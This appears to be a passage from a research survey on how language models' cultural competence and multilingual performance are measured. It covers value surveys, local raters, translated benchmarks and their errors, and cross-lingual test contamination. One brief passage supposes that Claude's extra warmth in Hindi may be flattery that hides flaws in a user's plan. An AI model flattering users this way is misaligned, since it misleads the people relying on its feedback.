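Test-makers must decide whose answers count, and they usually go by country or language. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only a small part of culture, such as national values or trivia.

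Language is a poor proxy for culture when very different societies share it. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on questions about North Korea than on questions about South Korea, although both sets were in Korean. Country borders are not much better. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises *BLEnD* and several other benchmarks for using national groups that hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. The criticism is only partly fair to *BLEnD*, which treats West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria separately. But *BLEnD* still relies on about five people per question, sometimes from the same locality, and on average only 3.16 of the five gave the most common answer.

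*CulturalBench* requires four out of five people to agree on an answer, which makes the answer key reliable but also removes customs that vary within a country. Chiu and colleagues noticed this with the United Kingdom, where people in England may not know Welsh customs, so they sent questions about those customs to people living in Wales. In most other countries, the recruitment platform did not let them select people by region.

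### Value surveys

To test how well models fit cultural norms, researchers often give them questionnaires written for people. A common one has ten questions on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride. A statistical method condenses the answers into two coordinates on a "cultural map", one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested 12 models using a map of 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all landed in the self-expressive half, towards Western, English-speaking countries.

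The position of any single model is much less certain. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. When a question asking how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale of 1 to 10 was reworded in 29 ways, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer in 25 of them.

Nguyen and Ahmad express this unreliability as a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

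NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the spread across rewordings, and σ_culture is the spread between different models' average answers. If these are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0 points, the ratio (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the difference the survey is meant to measure. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. But it also rises when all models give similar answers, because σ_culture then shrinks. The 42% is therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons between models, though it is only weak evidence against the claim that the models as a group lean Western.

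Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five leading models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to choose between them, but it always chose "no preference" when that was an option.

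*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) is more favourable to surveys, reporting that alignment scores stayed strongly correlated when the prompts changed. Both results can be true, because a new format can shift many scores by a similar amount without changing their order. But even a perfectly stable survey would measure only stated opinions. A model that agrees that people should respect authority may still draft a letter that an elder finds insulting.

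### Open answers rated by local people

Having local people rate free-form answers is the most direct test, and it can give very different results from a quiz. Uzor and colleagues collected 296 questions about the Igbo of southern Nigeria from community sources, on topics such as kinship, burial and proverbs. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Models answered each question both by choosing from four options and by explaining the answer in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist rated eight models' explanations on a sample of 59 questions.

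On that sample, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0% of the time. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. For six of the eight models, cultural accuracy ratings did not clearly differ between English and Igbo, so weak Igbo was not the main problem.

The gap is probably real, but two things may exaggerate it. Only one person rated the answers, and another Igbo speaker might have been less strict. Some of the wrong options also look easy to rule out, such as one for a proverb about sharing within the extended family that recommends ignoring family hierarchies "to promote absolute egalitarianism". The models are also at least a generation old, and newer ones may explain much more.

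### The coverage argument

The most common explanation for why models' cultural competence varies so much between places is that the training data covers some communities thinly. This explanation rests on three premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The least controversial claim is that models learn local facts and norms from text and from people's ratings. A model can learn about kitchens in Patna, for example, only from what people write or from raters who mark bad advice down. Chiu and colleagues suspect that ratings help explain why models did fairly well on South Asia, where companies hire many annotators. This is a guess, and the large amount of English text produced in India may also explain the result.

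Most languages have very little text online, and instruction data is mostly in English, so some communities supply little of either. The amount of text can even overstate coverage, because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Myung and colleagues chose their questions with this in mind, noting that web text rarely records what people keep in their backyards, except in a few well-documented regions such as North America.

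The remaining premise is that training on other languages improves shared skills more than knowledge of local facts. Arithmetic and the behaviour of bacteria in milk are the same everywhere, so text in any language can teach them. A model can learn a local custom only if it appears in the training data, and even then the cross-lingual knowledge gap may keep the model from recalling it in another language. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average cultural accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo, possibly because it could recall some facts mainly in Igbo. No other model improved in this way.

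The premise that a local language gives a model better access to local facts is hard to test, because a model that reads the language badly cannot benefit from them. In *BLEnD*, models answered local questions better in the local language than in English for Spanish and Chinese, but did better in English for Amharic, Sundanese and Azerbaijani. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tries to separate the two effects in 13 languages by comparing general questions in the local language, which show how well a model handles that language, with questions about local culture in both the local language and English.

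If the premises hold, models should be less culturally competent where their training data has less coverage. This fits the quiz results well but explains norms less well. The Qwen models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested were trained heavily on Chinese text, yet they still landed in the self-expressive half of the map. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, so the result does not show how the models would answer in Chinese.

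Models built in a region are another way to test whether data coverage limits cultural competence, but the results conflict. In *CulturalBench*, the French company Mistral's large model scored 44.6% on Western Europe against GPT-4o's 56.2%, and Chinese models also trailed GPT-4o on East Asia. In *BLEnD*, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 scored highest on China, and the Korean model HyperCLOVA X beat GPT-4 on North Korea. The language of the questions may explain the difference, because *CulturalBench* uses only English and the *BLEnD* results come from local languages. A company's location matters only if it brings in more local data.

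### Whether other text, size or search can fill the gaps

English texts describe nearly every country, so a culture can be partly represented in the data without its own language. Models know something about every region in *CulturalBench*, but their scores still differ widely between regions when both questions and answers are in English. On the hard version, seven leading models averaged 57.9% on North America and 37.8% on the Middle East. Texts written for outsiders also tend to cover festivals and famous dishes, and these were the subjects on which GPT-4 gave most of its stereotyped answers in *BLEnD*.

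Larger models learn more from rare text, so thin data coverage does not set a fixed limit on cultural competence. On the hard version of *CulturalBench*, Llama 3.1 scored 36.0% with 8 billion parameters and 54.6% with 70 billion, though only 51.9% with 405 billion. The strongest models of 2026 got most of the locally documented facts in *INCLUDE-2.0* right. However, even a larger model cannot learn facts that nobody has written down, and the models as a group failed some regional questions in *INCLUDE-2.0*.

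Web search could fill gaps in a model's cultural knowledge without retraining. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) connected a Gemini model to Google's search engine, and its score on *BLEnD* questions about Ethiopia rose from 60.3% to 74.2%. Before it had search access, the model chose Real Madrid over "coffee" as the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. With search, it found that Ethiopian Coffee is a sports club.

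Search also made the model worse at avoiding stereotypes. When given a stereotype and asked to guess a person's nationality, it more often named the stereotyped country instead of expressing uncertainty. Search did not clearly improve open-ended answers either. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had the model write stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. The ratings were about the same with and without search, partly because the model with search sometimes wrote a summary instead of a story.

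The benefit of giving models outside information varies widely across models and questions. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière cut one model's errors on a Latin American quiz by 72% by giving it a database of linked facts, and by 78% when they built the database with the quiz in mind (*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, 2026). On *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural questions from local sources, web search raised GPT-5.2's score by only 4 to 5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.5% with search. Search engines index many local sources poorly, and models do not always make good use of what they find.

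Search seems to work well where the facts are already online in a form that software can find. *CORAL* (2026) notes that rewording or translating a query cannot help when the relevant evidence is missing or when global sources crowd it out. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026) describes a system that looks up regional documents, but still reports low accuracy in Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. Search therefore also depends on coverage, but on what the web contains today rather than what it contained when the developer collected the training data.

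### Telling the model about oneself

Users can also state their context, and for local circumstances this should often be enough. If the police officer adds that his station has no equipment, almost any current model can suggest exercises that need none, because it has already learned many of them.

Stating an identity works less well, because the result depends on what the model has learned about that identity. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a professor or a married woman from one of two Igbo states. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained about 10 points on the multiple-choice questions, while AfriqueQwen, a model trained on African data, lost 5 or 6. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer opinion surveys as people from 15 countries would. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the gap between different countries'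 answers. Optimising the prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, so people's answers were still closer to those from another country than to the model's.

Users also have to notice a model's wrong assumption before they can correct it. Someone who has never heard of a Nordic track may conclude that the advice is not meant for people like them. American users seldom have to explain their circumstances, so relying on users to do so leaves most of the extra work to the people the model serves worst.

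### The language of a request as a hint

The language people write in gives the model a hint about them, even when they say nothing about themselves. The clearest evidence that models act on this hint comes from Jain and Chopra, who had five open models answer 20 requests for advice in six languages. They based the requests on real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request ten times in each language, giving 6,000 answers, and an LLM judge scored them out of 5. All five models did best in English.

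The judge might have scored answers lower just for being in Hindi, so Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers were worse. Two of the models, Sarvam-m and Magistral, are versions of the same Mistral model, yet Sarvam-m did well in Hindi and Magistral in Chinese and Portuguese, so later training can evidently change which languages a model gives good advice in.

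The finding that answers reflect the culture of the language is less secure. The judge had to assign each answer to one of six cultures, one for each language, so even a faint trace of a culture could decide the label. A second experiment supports the finding without relying on a judge. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 *CulturalBench* questions about 29 regions into the other five languages and gave them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on a given country's questions changed more with the language than when they added random characters to the prompts. Translation errors may account for some of the change.

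Treating a user's language as a hint about their culture helps some users but gives others unsuitable advice. A Hindi speaker in Patna probably wants advice that assumes an Indian household, but a Hindi speaker in London may not.

The tone of answers also changes with language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. The conversations all involved subjective tasks, such as giving feedback, and were split equally among three Claude models. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each of its answers. A statistical method grouped values that tended to occur together into four axes, including one from warmth to rigour and another from deference to caution.

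Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the differences should not simply reflect what people in each language ask for. The company gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. The Hindi speaker may come away thinking better of the plan.

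The four axes together captured only 15% of the variation in Claude's values across conversations. The study also does not show whether the differences between languages are good or bad. Extra warmth in Hindi could be ordinary politeness or flattery that hides a flaw in the plan. Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages' data contains more of certain kinds of writing, such as professional text. Nobody asked speakers which tone they preferred, so the study cannot show whether Claude's tone fits their norms.

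### Writing suggestions that lean American

Many people now use language models inside email programs and word processors, which suggest the next few words but give users no place to explain their background. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested the effect of such suggestions on 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

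| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often software could tell the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who mentioned sushi as a favourite food | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

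The two groups wrote more alike with suggestions, and Indian writers moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the reverse. The emails give the most striking result, because they contain no dishes or festivals that reveal the writer's country. With suggestions, the software did little better than the 55% it would have got by always answering "India". The numbers for public figures, Christmas and sushi are too small to show that anyone's choices changed.

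Suggestions saved both groups about a third of their writing time. Indian writers accepted 25% of them, compared with 19% for the other group, but gained less speed from each one. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit suggestions in more of their texts, 63.5% compared with 59.4%. That difference may be due to chance, because their test treated repeated samples of the same texts as new data.

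GPT-4o had information about Indian food and festivals, and its suggestions adapted once a writer had typed enough Indian context, so a simple lack of data about India does not explain these results. But its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. When it has little context, a model trained to predict text will tend to suggest what is most common in its data, so it can have information about a culture's customs and still not suggest them first. Even when Indians wrote about Diwali, the texts written with suggestions had more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and less about worshipping the goddess Laxmi, than those written without.

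## Translating English tests: how it is done and what goes wrong

The quickest way to test a model in Latvian or Yoruba is to translate an existing English test. Many of the per-language scores that AI companies publish come from tests made this way. These tests cost little and make it easy to compare languages, but a low score may be caused by translation errors rather than by the model.

### One question on its way into Latvian

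The test-maker starts by choosing an English source, often MMLU, which has about 14,000 exam questions. The source determines what the test covers, and any mistakes in it can carry over into the translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a science question that mentions "terrestrial plants" where its writer must have meant planets, a mistake repeated in the German version.

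Software, people or both then translate the questions. For *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) translated 112 MMLU questions into Latvian and Giriama, which has about 700,000 speakers, mostly in Kenya. They used a free translation service for the Latvian version, and a fluent speaker corrected mistakes that might confuse a reader. Translation software repeatedly misidentified Giriama as Swahili, so a native speaker translated those questions by hand. The researchers could reuse the English answer key for scoring.

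One of the questions is what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to a nursery rhyme. The answer, "blue", comes from a line American children learn, "In 1492, Columbus sailed the ocean blue".

| Part of the question | English | Machine translation | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the answer comes from | the children's nursery rhyme | bērnu bērnudārza atskaņu | bērnudārza pantiņu |
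| Option A | calm | Mierīgs | Mierīgu |
| Option B (correct) | blue | zils | Zilu |
| Option C | windy | Vējains | Vējainu |
| Option D | really big | Ļoti liels | Ļoti lielu |

### Four ways to spoil a question

The software translated "rhyme" into Latvian as *atskaņu*, which means a rhyme in the sense of matching sounds, so the editor changed it to *pantiņu*, a little verse. A model could probably still answer correctly despite this error, but other mistranslations change the answer. In a French version of MMLU, "wrong" in a question about morals became *faux*, which means "false". In Ukrainian, the option "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, became "only me".

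Professional translators make such mistakes too. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found a mathematics problem whose English original prices "every second glass" at 60% of the full price. The German version has "each additional glass" instead. For 16 glasses at $5, the English wording gives $64 and the German gives $50. The answer key has $64, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong.

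Translation can make the answer options ungrammatical or reveal the correct one. Latvian words change their endings with their role in the sentence, but in one test item the translation software left all four options in their dictionary form, which does not fit the question. It also happened to write only the correct option without a capital letter. A more serious fault appears in a Ukrainian item whose English original asks whether the bed or the blanket "was not ruined" by spilled wine. Ukrainian past-tense verbs agree in gender with their subject, and the translation uses the neuter form, which fits "bed" but not "blanket", so a model can pick the right answer from the ending alone. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, trace many such faults to software that translates the question and its options separately.

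Translationese is wording that a reader can understand but no native writer would choose. Even after editing, the Latvian question follows the English almost word for word, including the odd phrase "what type of ocean". In a Ukrainian item about a high jump, a girl "passes through" the bar instead of clearing it. A good score on such text is weak evidence that a model can handle the language as people write it.

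Even a perfect translation would not fix the last problem. "Blue" is correct only because it rhymes with "ninety-two" in English. A Latvian who knows a lot about Columbus and the Atlantic could reasonably choose "really big". In Latvian, the question tests whether a model can recall an American rhyme from a Latvian description of it, an ability that Latvian users have little need for.

### How much of the exam depends on culture

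*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) measured how many MMLU questions require knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect to answer correctly. About 200 professional and volunteer annotators judged 2,850 questions, 50 drawn at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Questions that required any of these kinds of knowledge counted as "culturally sensitive", and the rest as "culturally agnostic".

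By this definition, 28% of the questions, or about 800, were sensitive. Slightly more than half of those needed only geographic knowledge, and a third needed only cultural knowledge. The share of sensitive questions ranged from 3% in science, technology and mathematics to 68% in the humanities.

The sensitive questions were mostly about the West. North America had 64.5% of the region labels and Europe had 20.4%. Western culture had 86.5% of the culture labels, and the United States accounted for 73.9% of those. South Asian culture had 4.0% and East Asian culture 3.1%. A typical question is about voting behaviour in the United States.

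Singh and colleagues also built a better translation of the whole exam, covering 42 languages including English. Professionals translated or edited the text in 14 languages, volunteers edited it in 11, and the remaining 16 have plain machine translation. Even where people edited, they changed only a small part of the 14,000 questions, about 789 per language for the professionals and 362 for the volunteers. An average over all 42 languages, such as Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.1, therefore mixes text of very different quality.

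Singh and colleagues tested whether culture affects rankings by ranking 14 models in each language on all the annotated questions, then separately on the culturally agnostic and culturally sensitive ones. They report that rankings moved from their full-set positions by an average of 3.7 places on the agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones.

These figures seem to be totals for all 14 models in a language, so they don't mean that a typical model moved seven places. The paper's table of rank changes for 16 languages shows no model moving more than three places. Adding up the moves in each language gives averages of 3.6 and 7.8, close to the reported figures. The average model therefore moved about a quarter of a place on the agnostic questions and just over half a place on the sensitive ones.

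Rankings would have changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the culturally agnostic ones even if culture made no difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one. The sensitive set is also much smaller, so chance affects its rankings more. Science, technology and mathematics make up a third of the full set but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions, so a model that is relatively weak at mathematics will tend to rank higher on the sensitive set.

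A model's rank on the exam depends somewhat on the kind of question. This does not show which model knows most about life in Nigeria or Nepal, because models gain on the sensitive questions mainly by knowing more about America. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two sets of questions separately, but concede that labelling the bias adds no local content.

### Flawed questions in Icelandic

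Ordinary translated tests can be much worse than *Global MMLU*. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) examined 12 tests that two public leaderboards use, or have available, for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled 1,736 items as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covers wrong answers and obviously bad machine translation.

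None of the 250 items checked in a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, was valid. In machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% were valid, though only 28 were checked. By contrast, people had translated WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to, and adapted it to Iceland. None of the 109 items checked in that version was severely flawed.

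The two leaderboards use different translations of ARC, a set of American school science questions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both. Of the 112 items checked in each, 37% were severely flawed and 20% were valid in one version, compared with 7% and 55% in the other. One item in the worse version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. The same model can evidently produce very different translations depending on how people instruct it and check its work.

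Belebele is a reading test whose makers say they used no machine translation, but it contains suspicious errors. In one Icelandic item, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the option names the bird.

These shares are approximate. The annotators often knew which tests were machine-translated, and they agreed poorly on three of them, including MMLU and the worse version of ARC. For HellaSwag, they disagreed only about how bad the items were. The annotators did not measure how the flaws affected scores, and a model may well answer a clumsily worded question correctly.

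### How much of a language gap is translation error

Peter and colleagues measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated into ten languages. On the original test, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. A gap that large would be surprising for a language with as much text as French.

The program that read the answers was part of the cause. In French, two thousand is often written as 2.000, which the program read as 2. It also failed on Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma models often used. Peter and colleagues fixed the program, then corrected the questions, including 22 in the English original. The table shows how many points each model scored below its English result.

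| Model and language | Original test | Program fixed | Questions corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Swahili | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

The gap almost disappeared for GPT-5, but most of the Swahili gap remained for GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. That remaining gap was probably real.

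However, the method of correction favours small gaps. Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong. They had Gemini retranslate these, and repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve the questions. If the models had all misunderstood a good Telugu sentence, this procedure might have replaced it with an easier one.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect without changing any questions. They used tests that the translation service DeepL had put into 20 European languages, and had GPT-5.2 and other models mark translation errors in a sample. They then compared how often eight models answered correctly with and without an error, allowing for the language, the test and whether the model got the English version right. An error went with a drop of 6 to 8 points in the chance of a correct answer. With GPT-5.2's markings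 the drop was 6.76 points, and errors affected 63% of the cases, so the overall loss was about

0.63 × 6.76 ≈ 4.3 points

This is a correlation, and a sentence that is hard to translate may also be harder for a model to follow. GPT-5.2 also agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. But the estimate is plausible. The errors lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount, so removing their estimated effect hardly changed the ranking. A badly translated test can therefore still show which model is best in Lithuanian, even if it exaggerates the gap between Lithuanian and English scores.

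The Latvian results are similar. Six models from 2024 averaged 83.6% in English, 71.3% in machine-translated Latvian and 74.3% after the translation was edited. Editing closed about a quarter of the gap, although with only 112 questions the improvement could be due to chance. In Giriama, the average was 47.6%, 36 points below English, on questions that a native speaker had translated. Translation errors can explain a gap of a few points, but only an exceptionally bad translation would produce a 36-point gap.

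### Where translation works well

The best argument for translated tests is that they use the same questions in every language. Suppose a model answers 250 questions in both English and Yoruba. It gets 150 right in both languages, 25 only in English, 10 only in Yoruba and 65 in neither, so it scores 70% in English and 64% in Yoruba. Because the questions match, only the 35 with different results affect the comparison, and the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. If the same scores came from two unrelated sets of 250 questions, the margin would be about 8.2 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance, or could mean that one set was harder.

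Translating an exam is also cheaper than writing a new one. A team with little money can translate an existing exam with software and pay one speaker of the language to correct it, whereas a new exam would need writers and subject experts in each language.

Translation works best for tests of mathematics and logic, but these tests may not measure much language ability. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) manually classified the errors that a large Qwen3 model made on competition mathematics translated into 11 languages. Most were mistakes in logic or calculation, and few came from misunderstanding the question. A higher score on such a test may therefore mean only that the model has become better at mathematics.

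### Automating the checks

Yukhymenko and colleagues tried to get better translations without paying people to check them. Their software has a language model translate each question together with its answer options several times, usually five. In one method, the model merges these translations into a single version. In the other, called T-RANK, the model ranks them in five rounds, with the order rotated so that each translation appears once in every position. It then corrects the top-ranked translation. Merging takes six calls to the model per question, and T-RANK takes eleven.

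Researchers translated MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande into up to eight languages of eastern and southern Europe. For Ukrainian MMLU, an LLM judge rated the new translation better than *Global MMLU*'s in 62% of cases and worse in 14%. For Lithuanian, the figures were 53% and 25%. Four small open models also scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 points on WinoGrande and 0.9 on MMLU.

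Higher scores are doubtful evidence of translation quality, because scores also rise when a question gives away its answer. WinoGrande is a partial exception. The new version hides the verb endings that gave answers away, which should have lowered scores, but they mostly rose. Models used as judges are also biased by the order in which they see the translations. Even with the rotation, they gave the translation shown second an average rank of 2.06, while an unbiased judge would have averaged about 3.

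Professional translators still did better on some tests. All four models scored higher on a professional Bulgarian translation of WinoGrande than on the automated one, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and three of the four scored higher on the professional MMLU. Scores were higher on the automated versions of HellaSwag and ARC. All eight languages have a fair amount of text online. The method depends on a model that already writes the language well, so it could not have helped with Giriama in 2024.

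### Translation skill as a substitute for tests

A more radical approach skips the translated exam and tests how well a model translates. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026), Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues had 14 open models translate English sentences into many languages. They used software to compare the results with human translations, and checked whether each model's translation quality in a language matched its scores on nine other tests in that language.

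For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the median correlation with the three best measures of translation quality was between 0.87 and 0.91. On Belebele, which allowed a comparison across 115 languages, the correlation with one of these measures reached 0.94.

Some of this agreement comes from how the tests were made. Belebele takes its passages from FLORES-200, which also supplied many of the sentences for translation, and the study's versions of HellaSwag and TruthfulQA are machine translations. A few of the correlations also rest on only three languages. The correlation was weakest for the tests that would add the most information. On INCLUDE, which uses real local exams, the median correlation across all the measures was 0.62, so translation quality accounted for about 38% of the variation (0.62²). On MGSM, the median was 0.72.

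Issaka and colleagues propose the method only as a first screening, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. A model that cannot translate simple sentences into Wolof is unlikely to give good advice in Wolof, though one that can translate them may still know nothing about life in Senegal. They also hope to screen thousands of languages, but the human translations they rely on exist for only about 200.

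### Replacing foreign content

Adaptation keeps the skill a question tests and replaces details unfamiliar to the people taking the test. Ingimundarson and colleagues point to an ARC question about why Nevada gets so little rain, which means little to an Icelandic pupil. Nevada is dry mainly because mountains to the west catch the rain. An adapter could ask the same about the highlands north of Vatnajökull, which are dry because the glacier and the high ground beneath it block wet winds from the south. The pupil would still need to understand how mountains affect rainfall.

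Adapting test questions takes judgement, because someone has to decide what each question is testing. In one of the Icelandic versions of ARC, software adapted names without that judgement. A question about how Louis Pasteur's process for milk helps people now credits the process to "Louis Guðmundsson". The change removed the famous name, which was a clue to the answer.

The Columbus question tests only memory of a rhyme, so an adapter would have to find another rhyme. In Bhojpuri, the question could be what Uncle Moon brings in a golden bowl in a well-known lullaby (milk and rice). This is a fair question for a Bhojpuri speaker, but nobody knows whether it is as hard as the original. If a model answers the Columbus question correctly in English but gets the lullaby question wrong in Bhojpuri, it may be weak in Bhojpuri, or its training data may have included the American rhyme far more often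 than the lullaby.

Adapting questions can distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a team adapts the 28% of MMLU that is culturally sensitive, and a model that is equally good in both languages scores 10 points lower on the new questions than on the originals. Its total score then falls by 2.8 points, which is about the size of many of the gaps that developers now report for well-supported languages. The team can avoid this problem by comparing languages only on the unchanged questions and reporting the adapted ones separately. It can also give both versions of the adapted questions to people who know the culture concerned, to see whether one is harder.

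## Coverage, leaked items and automatic graders: what the scores can show

The tests for most languages are few and narrow, whether translated or not. In October 2026 Uppadhyay and colleagues published an audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many benchmarks bundle older tests, so they separated these and removed repeats, which left 242 datasets in 219 languages. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract each dataset's details from its paper, such as its languages, its tasks and whether its makers had translated it, and then checked the results by hand.

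### Many languages, few kinds of test

The audit counts pairs of dataset and language, so a dataset in ten languages counts ten times. By this measure, 56% of the pairs are translations from English, 36% are original work in the language and 8% are partly adapted. If each dataset is counted once, 53% are original and 35% are translated. The shares differ because translated datasets tend to cover more languages. The labels contain some errors. For example, Uppadhyay and colleagues list *IrokoBench* among the African benchmarks created from scratch, although its tests are translations of English ones.

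Researchers test few abilities in low-resource languages, even though 65% of the languages are at levels 0 and 1 of the 2020 scale. The audit sorts tasks into 15 kinds, and the ten languages at the top level have tests for a median of 14. The 160 languages at levels 0 to 2 typically have tests for one to three, usually in a single benchmark. At level 0, translation and classifying texts by sentiment or topic make up more than half of all pairs, and tests of whether a model follows instructions make up about 1%.

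Safety tests for these languages are rare, making up about 1% (roughly two) of the 178 pairs at level 0. Some regions are also nearly absent. The benchmarks cover only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks include details such as where the annotators came from, and 17 include what they were paid. When a language has just one dataset, people using its scores have no second test to help them find errors or leaked items in the first.

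### How leaked items cross languages

Most benchmarks are public, so crawlers can collect them, and a developer may end up training a model on questions later used to test it. Researchers call this contamination. The usual check is to search the training text for runs of words that also occur in the test. This search misses translated questions, since translation changes nearly every word.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested whether training a model on translated test questions can raise its scores on the originals. They used Llama 3 to translate three English tests into seven languages, trained models on the translations until the models had memorised much of them, and then ran the models on the English tests. The table shows some results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU and on MathQA, a mathematics test.

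| Version of the test in the extra training | English MMLU | English MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 42.0% |
| German | 65.3% | 88.2% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 86.6% |
| French | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 94.0% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Training on a Spanish translation raised the English MMLU score by 17 points and more than doubled the mathematics score. The effect was less reliable on a school science test, where training on the Korean version lowered the English score, perhaps because the translation was poor. These are worst cases, because a real leak might include a question only once or twice among trillions of training tokens.

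The common detectors missed nearly all of these leaks. One of them gives the model a question and measures how much of the answer options' wording the model reproduces. On MMLU, the model trained on the English test reproduced 73%, the original model 10%, and the models trained on translations only 2–5%.

Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a check that does not depend on wording. It replaces the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. A question about which gas plants absorb might have the options carbon dioxide, Paris, 1789 and the femur. This version should be easier for a model that can answer the question properly, but a model that has memorised the test has learned all four options as correct answers, so its score may improve little. In their experiments, the check found leaks that the other detectors had missed.

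Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026) found a similar effect with Arabic. They trained four small models on English material plus none, some or all of the MMLU test questions in Arabic. When the training included all the questions, Mistral 7B's score on the English test rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the other three models gained 3 to 10 points. A detector that looks for suspiciously confident predictions did no better than chance. Part of the gain may come simply from more practice with exam questions, because the models that got the Arabic questions also got more training material.

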